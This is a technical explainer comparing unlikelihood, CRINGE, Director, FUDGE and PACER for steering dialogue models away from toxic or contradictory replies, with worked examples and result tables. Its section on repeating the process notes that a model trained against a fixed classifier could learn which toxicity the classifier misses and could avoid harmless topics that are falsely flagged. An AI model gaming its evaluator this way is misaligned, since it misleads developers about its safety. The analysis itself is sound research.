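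| Flagged word | Alternative | CRINGE | Unlikelihood | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CRINGE differs most in the third row. Suppose that twenty words, one of them an insult, each have a probability of 0.05, as might happen when the model is choosing an adjective and has no strong preference. One unlikelihood step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the insult's probability only from 0.050 to 0.048, while an average CRINGE step with k = 5 lowers it to 0.030. This matters for chatbots that use beam search, as those of Adolphs and colleagues do, because a word with a probability of 0.05 can easily end up in the reply if no other word is more likely. CRINGE makes this less likely because it acts on the word's rank.

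Once the flagged word is much less likely than the alternatives, the push weakens. With "stupid" at 0.01 and k = 2, the average push is about −0.02, which is twice the push from unlikelihood but much smaller than the −0.99 from reversed training. A weak push is desirable here. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single words to whole sequences, and finds that penalizing a sequence the model was already unlikely to write concentrates probability on its most likely one. CRINGE probably causes little of this, because its push is weak when the flagged word is already unlikely.

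### Harmless words in a flagged reply

CRINGE still pushes down the harmless words in a flagged reply. In "You are so stupid", it compares "are" with an alternative word and lowers the score of "are". If "are" has a probability of 0.90, the alternative can have at most 0.10, and the push is at least 0.90. CRINGE therefore pushes ordinary grammatical words down at least as hard as unlikelihood does.

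As with unlikelihood, training on good replies has to restore the probability of ordinary words such as "are". In the earlier example with one flagged reply for every good one, unlikelihood left "are" at a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.90. CRINGE with k = 5 would leave it at 0.26, if five other words share the remaining probability equally. Using ten good replies for each flagged one raises this to about 0.80.

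Lowering alpha works the same way. In this example, an alpha of 0.01 would leave "are" at 0.89. Adolphs and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 for toxic and contradictory replies, and used 0.5 for general conversation. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied the loss to LLaMA-7B, a larger model they were training to follow instructions, and found that values between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. They don't explain why the weight had to be so small. One likely reason is that each "bad" reply was the one people liked less out of two, so most of its words were probably fine.

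A force of p(1 − p) would avoid much of this, since it pushes a harmless word with probability 0.90 by only 0.09. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* gives this as a reason a model can learn from mistakes without losing its basic knowledge of language. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, only on its own wrong answers. Its accuracy on a standard set of competition problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% from a common reinforcement-learning method that also used right answers. The comparison with CRINGE is loose, because a program checked every answer and the model wrote new ones throughout training.

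Penalizing whole answers can do harm even in mathematics. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) estimates how much penalizing each token of a wrong answer would lower the likelihood of the right answers. Many of the tokens that would do the most damage if penalized were parts of correct steps, including words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection". A wrong solution shares much of its reasoning with a right one, just as a rude reply shares most of its grammar with a polite one.

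### The contrastive loss behind CRINGE

The formula comes from the loss that Jiang and colleagues designed against repetition, which Adolphs and colleagues describe their own as generalizing. The original compares the correct next word with each of the preceding words, up to 60 of them in the main experiments:

$$L = \log\left(1 + \sum_{\text{flagged}} e^{\,s_{\text{flagged}} - s_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

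When only one word is flagged, this loss is the same as the CRINGE loss with the correct word as the alternative, so CRINGE produces the same pushes of ±0.625 as in the earlier example whenever it samples "right".

When several words are flagged, CRINGE pushes each of them down. If a rule flags both "stupid" and "funny" and the correct word is "right", the pushes are −0.53 on "stupid", −0.16 on "funny" and +0.68 on "right". Unlikelihood doesn't guarantee that every flagged word falls, but this makes no difference for flagged replies.

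Jiang and colleagues also tested a loss that raises the correct word and lowers the recent ones separately, without comparing them. On Wikipedia text with greedy decoding, 31.8% of the four-word sequences from the model trained this way were repeats, compared with 0.8% for the contrastive loss. This suggests that the comparison itself helps, but the gap may also come from how the two losses combine their penalties. The separate version averages them over all the recent words, so each word gets only a small share, while the contrastive loss adds them up.

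The contrastive loss was also more stable, still producing grammatical text at ten times the learning rate at which sequence-level unlikelihood had produced strings of "blind blind blind". CRINGE may not be as stable, because Jiang and colleagues always knew the correct word and also trained on it directly with the cross-entropy loss at the same position. CRINGE uses a guessed replacement, which allows it to work on any flagged reply, and its cross-entropy loss applies only to other replies.

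### When the alternatives are also bad

Adolphs and colleagues interpret the guess in two ways. The model can serve as an approximate source of correct words, or the loss can ensure that the flagged word usually ranks below the model's other top choices. The second is a weaker claim, but the calculation is the same in both cases and raises the score of whichever word the program draws. They acknowledge that this assumes a model "already sufficiently good" to supply reasonable candidates. They saw improvements in models with about 400 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but didn't study how the quality of the model affects the result.

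The assumption is most doubtful in the conversations where people are most likely to flag something. Suppose an abusive message has made insults the model's most likely continuations, and after "You are so" it predicts "stupid" at 0.50, "dumb" at 0.30, "ugly" at 0.15 and "right" at 0.05. These probabilities are the same as in the first example, so the pushes are too. "Dumb" gets +0.42, "ugly" gets +0.26 and "right" gets nothing. After one step, the three insults together still have a probability of about 0.95.

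More flags don't necessarily help. Suppose that other flagged replies contain "dumb" and "ugly" in the same place, equally often. Whichever insult is flagged, the top two alternatives are the other two insults, so each step only shifts the insults' logits relative to one another. The insults end up with probabilities of about 0.31 each, and "right" with less than 0.06. Unlikelihood would do better because it would raise the logit of "right" slightly at every step, eventually making "right" more likely than the insults.

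This problem occurs only when all k candidates are bad words. With k = 3, "right" would be among the candidates and its probability would start to rise. A larger k makes an acceptable candidate more likely, but it also lets in more words that make no sense. Cross-entropy training on good replies can also help by lifting "right" into the top two, after which CRINGE would push it further up.

The alternatives can also be poor for later words in a flagged reply, because the model predicts each word from the text before it, including the bad part. If the reply opens with an insult, the model's top predictions for the rest will tend to continue in the same tone, and CRINGE draws its alternatives from those predictions.

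There seems to be no experiment that measures how often CRINGE promotes bad words, but there is evidence of a similar problem in a related method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred replies too and shift it to replies with the opposite meaning. When DPO was used to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The paper traces the effect to pairs of replies that the model represents internally in similar ways, and removing such pairs largely prevented it. CRINGE picks individual words and doesn't use pairs, so this is only a warning that lowering the probability of one reply can raise that of a worse one.

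### Repeating the process

A fixed set of flagged replies cannot correct this, because it contains only what earlier speakers wrote. If training makes the model say "dumb" instead of "stupid", nobody has flagged the new reply. Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeat the process on the model's own replies, which is why the method's name includes "iterative".

1. Train the model on the good and flagged replies until it stops improving.
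2. Have it write new replies to the conversations in the original training set.
3. Label each new reply as good or bad with a classifier that has learned from the original good and bad examples.
4. Add the new replies and their labels to the training data, and train again.

The CRINGE paper tests one or two rounds of training. People could do the labeling in step 3, but a classifier is much cheaper. If the classifier recognizes "You are so dumb" as an insult, the second round pushes "dumb" down, so it can correct a bad choice of alternative in the first round. On the toxicity test, the second round raised the share of replies that the classifier accepted from 94.5% to 99.9%.

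The weakness is that the classifier's mistakes become training data. Suppose the model writes 1,000 replies, including 80 open insults and 20 sarcastic put-downs, and the classifier catches all the insults but none of the put-downs. The insults get the CRINGE loss, but the put-downs count as good replies, so the cross-entropy loss trains the model to write more of them. After the next round, the classifier may flag nothing even though the model has become more sarcastic.

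False positives from the classifier lead to over-suppression. If the classifier rejects polite replies because they mention a religion that often comes up in abusive ones, CRINGE lowers the probability of the words in those replies, probably including the name of the religion. The model then avoids the subject, and the classifier does not flag replies that avoid it.

Both kinds of error can grow from round to round because the classifier doesn't change. Xu and colleagues point out that it acts as a reward model, which in reinforcement learning scores a model's output in place of a person. Training against such a score tends to reinforce the reward model's mistakes. The main score in the toxicity experiments comes from the same classifier, so it cannot reveal these mistakes, but the separate toxicity check gave similar results.

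Some features of the procedure limit the effect of the classifier's errors. The original human labels stay in the training data, and two rounds leave little time for errors to build up. Xu and colleagues, who extended the loss to pairs of replies, begin their second round from the same starting model as the first, so the classifier's errors can carry over only through the new examples. A developer could have people check a sample of those examples before training on them.

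## Director: a second output layer that scores every candidate word

Director gives the model two output layers. One predicts the next word as usual, and the other estimates, for every word in the vocabulary, how likely a reply is to be good if it continues with that word. The program multiplies the two numbers as it writes, and a developer can change how much the second one counts without retraining. Unlikelihood and CRINGE build the flags into the model's word probabilities, so making their effect stronger or weaker requires training the model again.

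### The decoding rule

A language model gives P(x), the probability that the next word is x. The developer wants P(x | good), the probability of x in a good reply. (Both depend on the conversation so far, which the formulas leave out.) There are two ways to write the probability that the next word is x and the reply is good:

$$P(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x) = P(\text{good})\,P(x \mid \text{good})$$

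P(good) is the same for every x, so it only rescales the result. What remains is Bayes' rule:

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) \propto P(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)$$

The language model supplies the first factor on the right and a classifier supplies the second. Arora and colleagues then add an exponent, gamma:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x)\,P_{\text{class}}(x)^{\gamma}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A gamma of 0 gives back the ordinary language model, and a gamma of 1 is Bayes' rule. A gamma of 5 treats the classifier's score as if five independent classifiers had all given it, which nothing in Bayes' rule justifies. Even a gamma of 1 is only approximately right, because the two layers learn from different collections of text.

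Suppose that after "You are so" the classifier gives "stupid" a score of 0.1, "right" 0.9, "funny" 0.8 and "seven" 0.5. With gamma at 1, the products are 0.05, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.025. Dividing each by their sum, 0.465, gives the new probabilities.

| Word | Language model | Classifier score | Result, gamma = 1 | Result, gamma = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| right | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
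| funny | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| seven | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

The classifier also determines which words gain probability, whereas with unlikelihood that depends on the model's existing probabilities. This helps most in the earlier example where CRINGE had trouble, in which three insults share 95% of the probability and "right" has 5%. If the classifier scores each insult 0.1 and "right" 0.9, a gamma of 1 raises "right" to 32% and a gamma of 5 raises it above 99%. This works only if the classifier recognizes all three insults.

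### One network, two output layers

Director's two layers sit on top of the same network. The network reads the text so far and turns it into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the dialogue models that Arora and colleagues trained. The language-model layer computes a logit for each word from this list and applies softmax, so the words compete for a total probability of 1. The classifier layer also computes one raw score per word, but it puts each through a sigmoid function,

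$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

which turns the raw score s into a probability between 0 and 1 without reference to any other word. Every word can score 0.9 at once, or none.

Each word has its own row of weights in the classifier layer, so a single matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary. This takes about as much computation as the language-model layer, which accounts for a small part of the total in a big network. The network processes text strictly from left to right, so it can reuse its calculations for earlier words.

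Training alternates between two kinds of batch. Batches of ordinary text train the language-model layer with the cross-entropy loss. Batches of labelled replies train the classifier layer, with a loss of −log c for each word in a good reply and −log(1 − c) for each word in a flagged one, both multiplied by a separate training value of gamma. The loss for flagged words has the same formula as unlikelihood, but it acts on the classifier's score c instead of the language model's logits. The push on the classifier's raw score for a word is +(1 − c) in a good reply and −c in a flagged one. Both kinds of batch update the shared network, so the flags can still affect word prediction indirectly.

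### Harmless words in a flagged reply

With a reply-level flag, the classifier layer gets the same label for every word of the reply, just as the other two methods apply their losses to every word, but the effect on harmless words is different. If "are" follows "You" in equal numbers of good and flagged replies, the pushes +(1 − c) and −c cancel when the score c is 0.5. In general, the score settles at the share of good replies among those containing the word in that context. The language-model layer trains only on ordinary text and keeps "are" at 0.90.

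A middling score has little effect on a word's probability if the alternatives score about the same. When "are" and every other candidate after "You" score 0.5, the scores cancel and the probability of "are" stays at 0.90. In the same example, unlikelihood reduced it to 0.45 and CRINGE to 0.26, because both lower the word's probability directly.

The protection weakens if the alternatives score higher, which could easily happen because more insults start with "You are" than with "You might". If the other candidates score 0.8, a gamma of 1 lowers "are" only to 0.85, but a gamma of 5 lowers it to 0.46, about where unlikelihood left it. The probability of a harmless word that occurs only in flagged replies drops much further, because all its labels are negative and push its score towards 0.

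*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) raises another objection to copying the label to every word. The score of an unfinished reply should reflect all the ways it could continue, but this training uses only the one continuation in the data. For a common opening such as "You are", the labels of the many replies that share it average out to roughly the right score. A longer opening may occur only once, so that a single label determines its score. The paper instead requires only that the scores across the whole reply add up to the reply's rating, and reports that this gives better estimates.

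Most of the safety data used by Arora and colleagues consisted of single comments with no conversation around them, so they used each comment as both the message and the reply. This worked better than leaving the message empty, but it gave the network access to the whole comment while scoring its first word. When writing a real reply, the network never has the full reply in advance.

### Words that nobody labelled

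At each position in a labelled reply, training directly adjusts only the score of the word that occurred there. The scores of the tens of thousands of other words drift as the shared network changes. With gamma at 5, a drift to 0.98 would raise the probability of the nonsensical "seven" from 0.05 to 0.17. A drift to 0.2 would cut that probability to less than 0.0001, which would be just as bad if the word were harmless.

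Arora and colleagues therefore tried what they call explicit label normalisation, an extra loss that pulls the scores of all the other words at each position towards 0.5. With it, a safety classifier accepted 93.3% of replies, up from 90.3%, and a contradiction classifier accepted 94.2%, up from 92.1%. F1 rose slightly in both tests. The extra loss made little difference to repetition.

A score of 0.5 can still change a word's probability. A word keeps its probability only if its score, raised to the power gamma, equals the average of that quantity over all the words, weighted by the language model's probabilities. In the "You are so" example, the break-even score is 0.47 when gamma is 1, so "seven", at 0.5, gains very slightly. When gamma is 5, the break-even score is 0.74 and "seven" loses most of its probability. The problem is worse in a harmless conversation. If "stupid", "right" and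 "funny" all scored 0.9, a gamma of 5 would still reduce "seven" from 0.05 to 0.003, only because nobody had labelled it. A large gamma therefore favours words that occur in the labelled replies, and the effect will be strongest when those replies are few or cover a narrow range of subjects.

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens use a better default score for unlabelled words in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024). Their model first estimates a score for the text so far, then estimates how much each next word would change it. An extra loss pulls that change towards 0 for words drawn at random from the vocabulary. If the text so far scores 0.9, an unlabelled word then also scores 0.9, and its probability relative to the other typical words stays the same. Without the extra loss, toxicity fell by about the same amount, but the text was less fluent,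 as measured by another model's perplexity.

### Separate classifiers: reranking, FUDGE and PACER

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train a separate classifier. The simplest way to use one is reranking, in which the language model generates several complete replies and the classifier picks the best. This takes little compute, but it fails if every candidate is bad. Beam search makes that more likely, because the replies it keeps tend to be very similar. If all of them start with "You are so stupid", the classifier can only choose between different endings.

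*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies the classifier at every word. Like Director, it starts from Bayes' rule. The classifier reads the text so far with one candidate word added and predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property. To train it, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off after every word and give each resulting prefix the label of the whole text. To save time, *FUDGE* scores only the 200 most likely words. Yang and Klein mention that a multiplier could strengthen the classifier's influence, but they don't use one because it would depart from Bayes' rule.

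The FUDGE paper tested its method by having GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. A rule checked whether the new line had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence. GPT-2 alone never succeeded, a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE 44%. Perplexity, measured by a different model, rose from 44 to 71, so the lines became less natural.

*Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), which studies chatbots that forget which character they are playing, introduced PACER as a form of FUDGE that needs less computation. PACER's classifier scores about ten candidate words at only a small share of positions, such as 5%, and then reranks the finished replies. Human raters judged how often the bot took on its partner's identity in a fantasy role-playing game.

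| Method | Replies with a mistaken identity | Replies with no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| Reranking | 5.6% | 80.3% |
| PACER | 4.3% | 73.9% |
| Unlikelihood, likeliest word only | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| Unlikelihood, all words | 10.5% | 67.7% |

PACER reduced the mistakes most, but slightly fewer of its replies were free of any problem than the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood did worse than the ordinary model on both measures, even though a classifier had chosen which words to penalize. On this one task, changing word probabilities at decoding time reduced the mistakes, but training the model to give penalized words lower probabilities did not.

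A separate classifier slows down generation. Scoring ten candidates means running the classifier ten times for each word of the reply, and beam search multiplies this by the number of partial replies it keeps. Director gets all its scores from the same pass through the network that the language model already needs. Arora and colleagues timed the methods using dialogue models with 400 million parameters and separate classifiers with 300 million. FUDGE and PACER scored the ten most likely words.

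| Method | Safety test, seconds per reply | Contradiction test, seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| Reranking | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 1.988 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 3.726 | 7.561 |
| Director | 0.316 | 0.190 |

Director was about six times as fast as FUDGE on the safety test and about 39 times as fast on the contradiction test, and its replies had the highest classifier accuracy in both. Small differences in the table probably don't mean much. A variant of Director with the same layers took 0.523 seconds on the safety test, so reply length or the load on the machine must have affected the timings. PACER was slower than FUDGE in both tests, although it was meant to be faster.

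FUDGE still has a practical advantage, because it needs only the language model's output probabilities, while Director needs access to the network itself. A developer can attach the same FUDGE classifier to any model with the same vocabulary, including one they cannot retrain.

### What a single pass cannot represent

Running the candidate word through a whole network allows more complicated judgements than multiplying the context by one row of weights. Troshin and colleagues explain the difference using a table with a row for every context and a column for every word. A single-pass layer can fill this table only by mixing patterns, and it can have at most as many patterns as there are numbers in the list the network uses to represent the context. The resulting table therefore has a low rank.

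Their example of a rule that needs more is a list of names. Suppose one surname is allowed after each first name and many others are forbidden, in a different combination for each first name. With enough names, no mixture of a limited number of patterns can fit the list exactly. The same could be true when a chatbot should avoid a word only in combination with certain others.

In practice the limit seems to matter little for common faults. Troshin and his co-authors estimated that both their toxicity data and their product-review data fall well within it. They then trained a single-pass scorer to imitate a separate classifier that runs once per candidate. When they used each to steer GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, the trade-off between toxicity and fluency was about the same. Training the single-pass scorer directly on the human ratings made the text slightly less fluent at low levels of toxicity. One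 possible reason they give is that the same opening words appear with many conflicting ratings, while the separate classifier gives each opening one consistent score.

### Freezing the network

Because both layers share a network, training the classifier can damage word prediction. To prevent this, Arora and colleagues tried training the language model first, freezing it, and then training only the classifier layer. Setting gamma to 0 then restores the original model exactly.

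Freezing the network also makes the classifier weaker. On the safety test, the frozen version's replies had a classifier accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 90.3% for the full version and 60.7% for the ordinary model. The gap was much smaller on the contradiction test, where the frozen version scored 91.4% and the full version 92.1%. A network that has only learned to predict words apparently doesn't store everything that a single layer needs to recognize an insult. Yang and Klein saw a similar problem with an older method that also relied on small classifiers attached to GPT-2's last layer. That method never completed a couplet correctly, and they suspected that information about rhyme and metre was hard to extract from that layer.

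Giving the classifier extra layers would be a compromise between freezing and sharing. In preliminary experiments, Arora and colleagues found that extra layers made the classifier more accurate but used more memory and ran more slowly. They don't report figures.

### Fluency and the choice of gamma

With the shared network, the perplexity of the language-model layer rose slightly in some of the experiments. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the two tasks competing for the same weights and suggest that it might disappear in larger models, but they don't give the size of the increase. They also measured perplexity only for the language-model layer, while the chatbot picks its words from the product of both layers. At a gamma of 5, that product can be very different from the language-model layer's output, as the example shows.

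F1 does reflect the combined output, and it fell steadily as they raised gamma for decoding. The safest models combined a low gamma in training with a high one in decoding. For the safety test they chose 5 for decoding and 0.1 for training (one appendix gives 0.2). F1 was then 15.6, slightly below the ordinary model's 15.9. Only the safety test needed a decoding gamma much higher than the value given by Bayes' rule. The best decoding values for the other tests were close to it, at 1.0 for contradiction and 0.8 for repetition.

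Developers can adjust gamma after training, which is an advantage over alpha. If a chatbot becomes evasive, they can lower gamma the same day. However, this weakens every score at once, including the correct ones. Developers can also inspect the scores to see which words the classifier is suppressing. When the network scored a toxic reply from the ordinary model, for example, the offensive word was in the lowest tenth of the vocabulary.

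### The repetition test

Director and unlikelihood can be compared directly on repetition. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium continue passages with greedy decoding, then used a program to flag every token that belonged to a repeated sequence. They trained Director's classifier on these flags. The repeat score in the table counts repeated tokens and gives more weight to longer repeated sequences.

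| Method | Repeat score | Repeated three-token sequences | F1 | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 74.8 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 51 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 32.1 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 37 |
| Unlikelihood, sequence-level | 16.3 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 30 |
| Director, best version | 20.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 30 |
| Director, frozen network | 34.3 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 37 |
| Blocking repeated sequences | 21.0 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 44 |

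Sequence-level unlikelihood did slightly better than Director on every measure of quality in the table, probably because it trains on text the model has just written and can correct new kinds of repetition as they appear. Director's flagged examples all came from the original GPT-2, so it avoids the slow process of generating new text during training. A rule that forbids repeated three-token sequences requires no training and did about as well as Director, although in the printed examples the model sometimes repeated itself in slightly different words.

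Some of the improvement comes from the shorter continuations, which leave less room for repeats. When the researchers made a version of Director write 52 tokens every time, its repeat score was 36.0, still less than half the ordinary model's score at nearly the same length. With GPT-2 Large and a fixed length of 60 tokens, repeated three-token sequences fell from 12.1 to 1.4 and F1 stayed the same.

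### Guided decoding since Director

Research on steering a model while it writes has continued, mostly with a separate scorer and a frozen language model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats classifier guidance as one of the two main branches of guided decoding. The scorer is now usually a reward model trained on people's preferences between replies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the common rule as

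$$\text{score}(x) = \log P_{\text{LM}}(x) + w\,r(x)$$

where r is the reward and w is its weight. Director is the case in which r is the logarithm of the classifier score and w is gamma. The paper's own contribution is a way to calculate the trade-off between reward and safety, which developers otherwise have to find by trial and error.

Speed remained the main obstacle. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) saves time by storing the scorer's calculations for earlier words, but still runs the scorer once per candidate. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), another method of this kind, ARGS, took an average of 14 seconds per prompt.

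In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) returned to scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass, but with a separate network. They trained it so that the score of an unfinished reply matches the score of its best possible next word. They compared it with other guided methods, with DPO and with PPO, which uses reinforcement learning to train the preferences into the model itself. For each method, a small Llama model summarized 100 Reddit posts, and a different reward model scored the summaries.

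| Method | Language model | Average reward | Total time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | frozen | 0.98 | 2 |
| ARGS | frozen | 1.46 | 32 |
| Single-pass scorer | frozen | 2.05 | 5 |
| DPO | retrained | 2.08 | 2 |
| PPO | retrained | 2.05 | 2 |

On 50 dialogue prompts, the single-pass scorer matched the retrained models within the margin of error, scoring 1.80 against 1.73 for DPO and 1.92 for PPO. Its replies to the same prompt were also more varied than theirs. But it took more than twice as long to use, and a company that serves millions of users would face that delay on every reply, whereas it would only have to retrain a model once. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, similarly concludes that guidance recovers much of the benefit of full retraining but usually requires a dedicated reward model.

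Some newer methods try to avoid that requirement or to intervene less. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses no classifier and instead scores each word by how much more likely it is under a DPO-trained model than under the original model. It considers only words to which the trained model gives a reasonably high probability. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes work that steers only at the positions where the model's predictions are most uncertain, which is similar to PACER's 5%.

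Moderation systems also use word-by-word classifiers, but to stop a reply rather than change its words. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate network that classifies each token of a chatbot's reply as safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as it appears. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) replaces the language-model layer of a small network with a safety layer. This layer gives one score for the text so far, whereas Director scores every possible next word, so HaloGuard can stop a bad reply but cannot suggest a better one.

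These systems face the same difficulty with unfinished text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its classifier to forecast whether a reply will turn unsafe, much as FUDGE does, so it doesn't need labels marking the exact word where the reply becomes unsafe. *SentGuard* (2026) notes that checking every token takes a lot of computation and often means judging an incomplete thought, so it checks at the end of each sentence instead.

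The commercial system most similar to Director may be a recommendation system. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*. They worked on the live-streaming service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, whose model recommends a stream by writing a short code one symbol at a time, as a chatbot writes words. They attached a scoring layer to the model's network and trained the layer on whether users clicked, watched, followed or sent a gift. As in the frozen version of Director, training this layer does not change the shared network, but the layer is larger than Director's and takes each candidate as an input.

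In offline tests, guidance towards clicks raised the expected click reward by 3.2%, compared with 1.0% for DPO and 1.9% for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The recommendations included the right stream in 82.3% of cases, down from 82.7% and the same as with GRPO. In a two-week trial with real users, the click rate rose by 0.39% and watching time by 0.69%. The researchers guided the live system by clicks because follows and gifts are much rarer and so harder to predict reliably.

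## Experiments with human-labelled toxic and contradictory replies

Before these methods appeared, people had already labelled large numbers of toxic replies and replies that contradict what the speaker said earlier. Arora and colleagues built a test for each kind to evaluate Director, and Adolphs and colleagues reused both tests for CRINGE. In both tests, unlikelihood, CRINGE and Director produced far fewer bad replies than the ordinary model, but the tests are less reliable for judging which method is best or whether the new replies are any good.

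### The two tests

Both tests use BlenderBot, a dialogue model from Meta with 400 million parameters, trained on Reddit discussions.

The prompts in the toxicity test are abusive comments from Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a labelled collection of comments by Wikipedia users. The ordinary model tends to reply with abuse, often repeating the same insult, as people on Reddit do. The other methods learn from the training part of the same collection and two other labelled safety datasets. The score is the share of replies that a classifier labels safe.

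The contradiction test uses DECODE, a set of casual conversations with replies that people labelled as contradictory or not. In one conversation, a speaker can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas, but the ordinary model's next reply for that speaker is "I don't really gamble too much." A classifier trained on DECODE scores the models' replies.

Both tests also measure F1 on ConvAI2, the collection of small talk between strangers, to check that the model can still hold a normal conversation. Adolphs and colleagues report these results on the test data:

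| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Non-contradictory replies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 15.4 | 88.0% | 16.3 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 15.5 | 91.5% | 17.7 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| Sigmoid only | 94.7% | 16.5 | 93.8% | 18.9 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| Director, shared layer | 94.4% | 16.2 | 92.5% | 18.4 |
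| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

Two of the rows are variants the report has not yet described. "Sigmoid only" replaces the language model's softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each word, and trains the scores of flagged words towards 0. "Director, shared layer" computes the classifier scores from the language model's own logits instead of a second output layer. It uses only two extra parameters and comes within a point of the full Director on safety. Four quite different designs score between 94% and 96% on safety after a single round of training, so the choice among them seems to matter much less than using the flagged replies at all.

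### Small differences between the methods

Adolphs and colleagues copied the figures for FUDGE, PACER and reranking from the Director paper but trained Director again. The two sets of Director results show how much a score can vary between training runs.

| | Safe, Director paper | Safe, CRINGE paper | Non-contradictory, Director paper | Non-contradictory, CRINGE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60.7% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
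| Director | 90.3% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 94.7% |
| Director with label normalisation | 93.3% | – | 94.2% | – |

Director's safety score rose by 4.9 points in the second paper. Director and single-round CRINGE differ by only 0.7 points on safety and 0.6 on contradiction, and each leads on one of the two, so these results give no reason to prefer either method. Director was probably tested fairly, since three of its four authors also worked on CRINGE.

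Scores were also lower on the test data than on the validation data, which the researchers used to choose their settings. In Arora and colleagues' contradiction test, Director scored about 97% on the validation data and 92.1% on the test data.

Unlikelihood's lower safety score is harder to attribute to chance. It is 7.8 points below that of single-round CRINGE, although the researchers tried four values of alpha for each method. On contradiction, the gap is only 3 points.

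Repeated CRINGE has the best scores, but it also had a second round of training, on its own newly labelled replies. Unlikelihood and Director could have been trained on such replies too, but were not. The rise from 94.5% to 99.9% is therefore evidence for repeating the process, but provides little evidence about the CRINGE loss itself.

A more serious gap in the design is the lack of a model trained only on the good replies. The ordinary model in the safety test had seen Reddit and none of the safety data. The unlikelihood and CRINGE models had ordinary training on the acceptable examples as well as a penalty on the toxic ones. Some of their improvement must come from imitating better examples, and the table cannot show how much. (The problem is smaller for Director, whose language-model layer trained on Reddit only. The safety data went to its classifier layer.)

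Arora and colleagues also ran the safety test on a BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters. The ordinary version of this model was slightly more toxic than the small one, with 56.1% safe replies. Director raised this to 86.2%, compared with 71.4% for PACER and 66.6% for reranking. F1 stayed within 0.3 points for every method. Director scored lower than it had with the small model, but this may only be because the researchers reused the small model's settings.

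### The classifier as labeller and judge

Arora and colleagues call the toxicity classifier they used for evaluation independent, but they trained it on the same safety datasets as the methods they were evaluating, and they also used it as the reranker. Even though the same classifier chose and scored the reranked replies, only 74.6% passed. Apparently, for about a quarter of the prompts, none of the ordinary model's candidate replies could pass.

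In the CRINGE paper, the same classifier also labels the new replies for the second round, so a model could reach 99.9% by learning which kinds of toxicity the classifier misses.

Adolphs and colleagues checked for this with the Perspective API, a public toxicity-scoring service that was not used in training. The table compares the share of safe replies under each scoring method.

| Method | Original classifier, test | Perspective, test | Perspective, validation |
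|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 59.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

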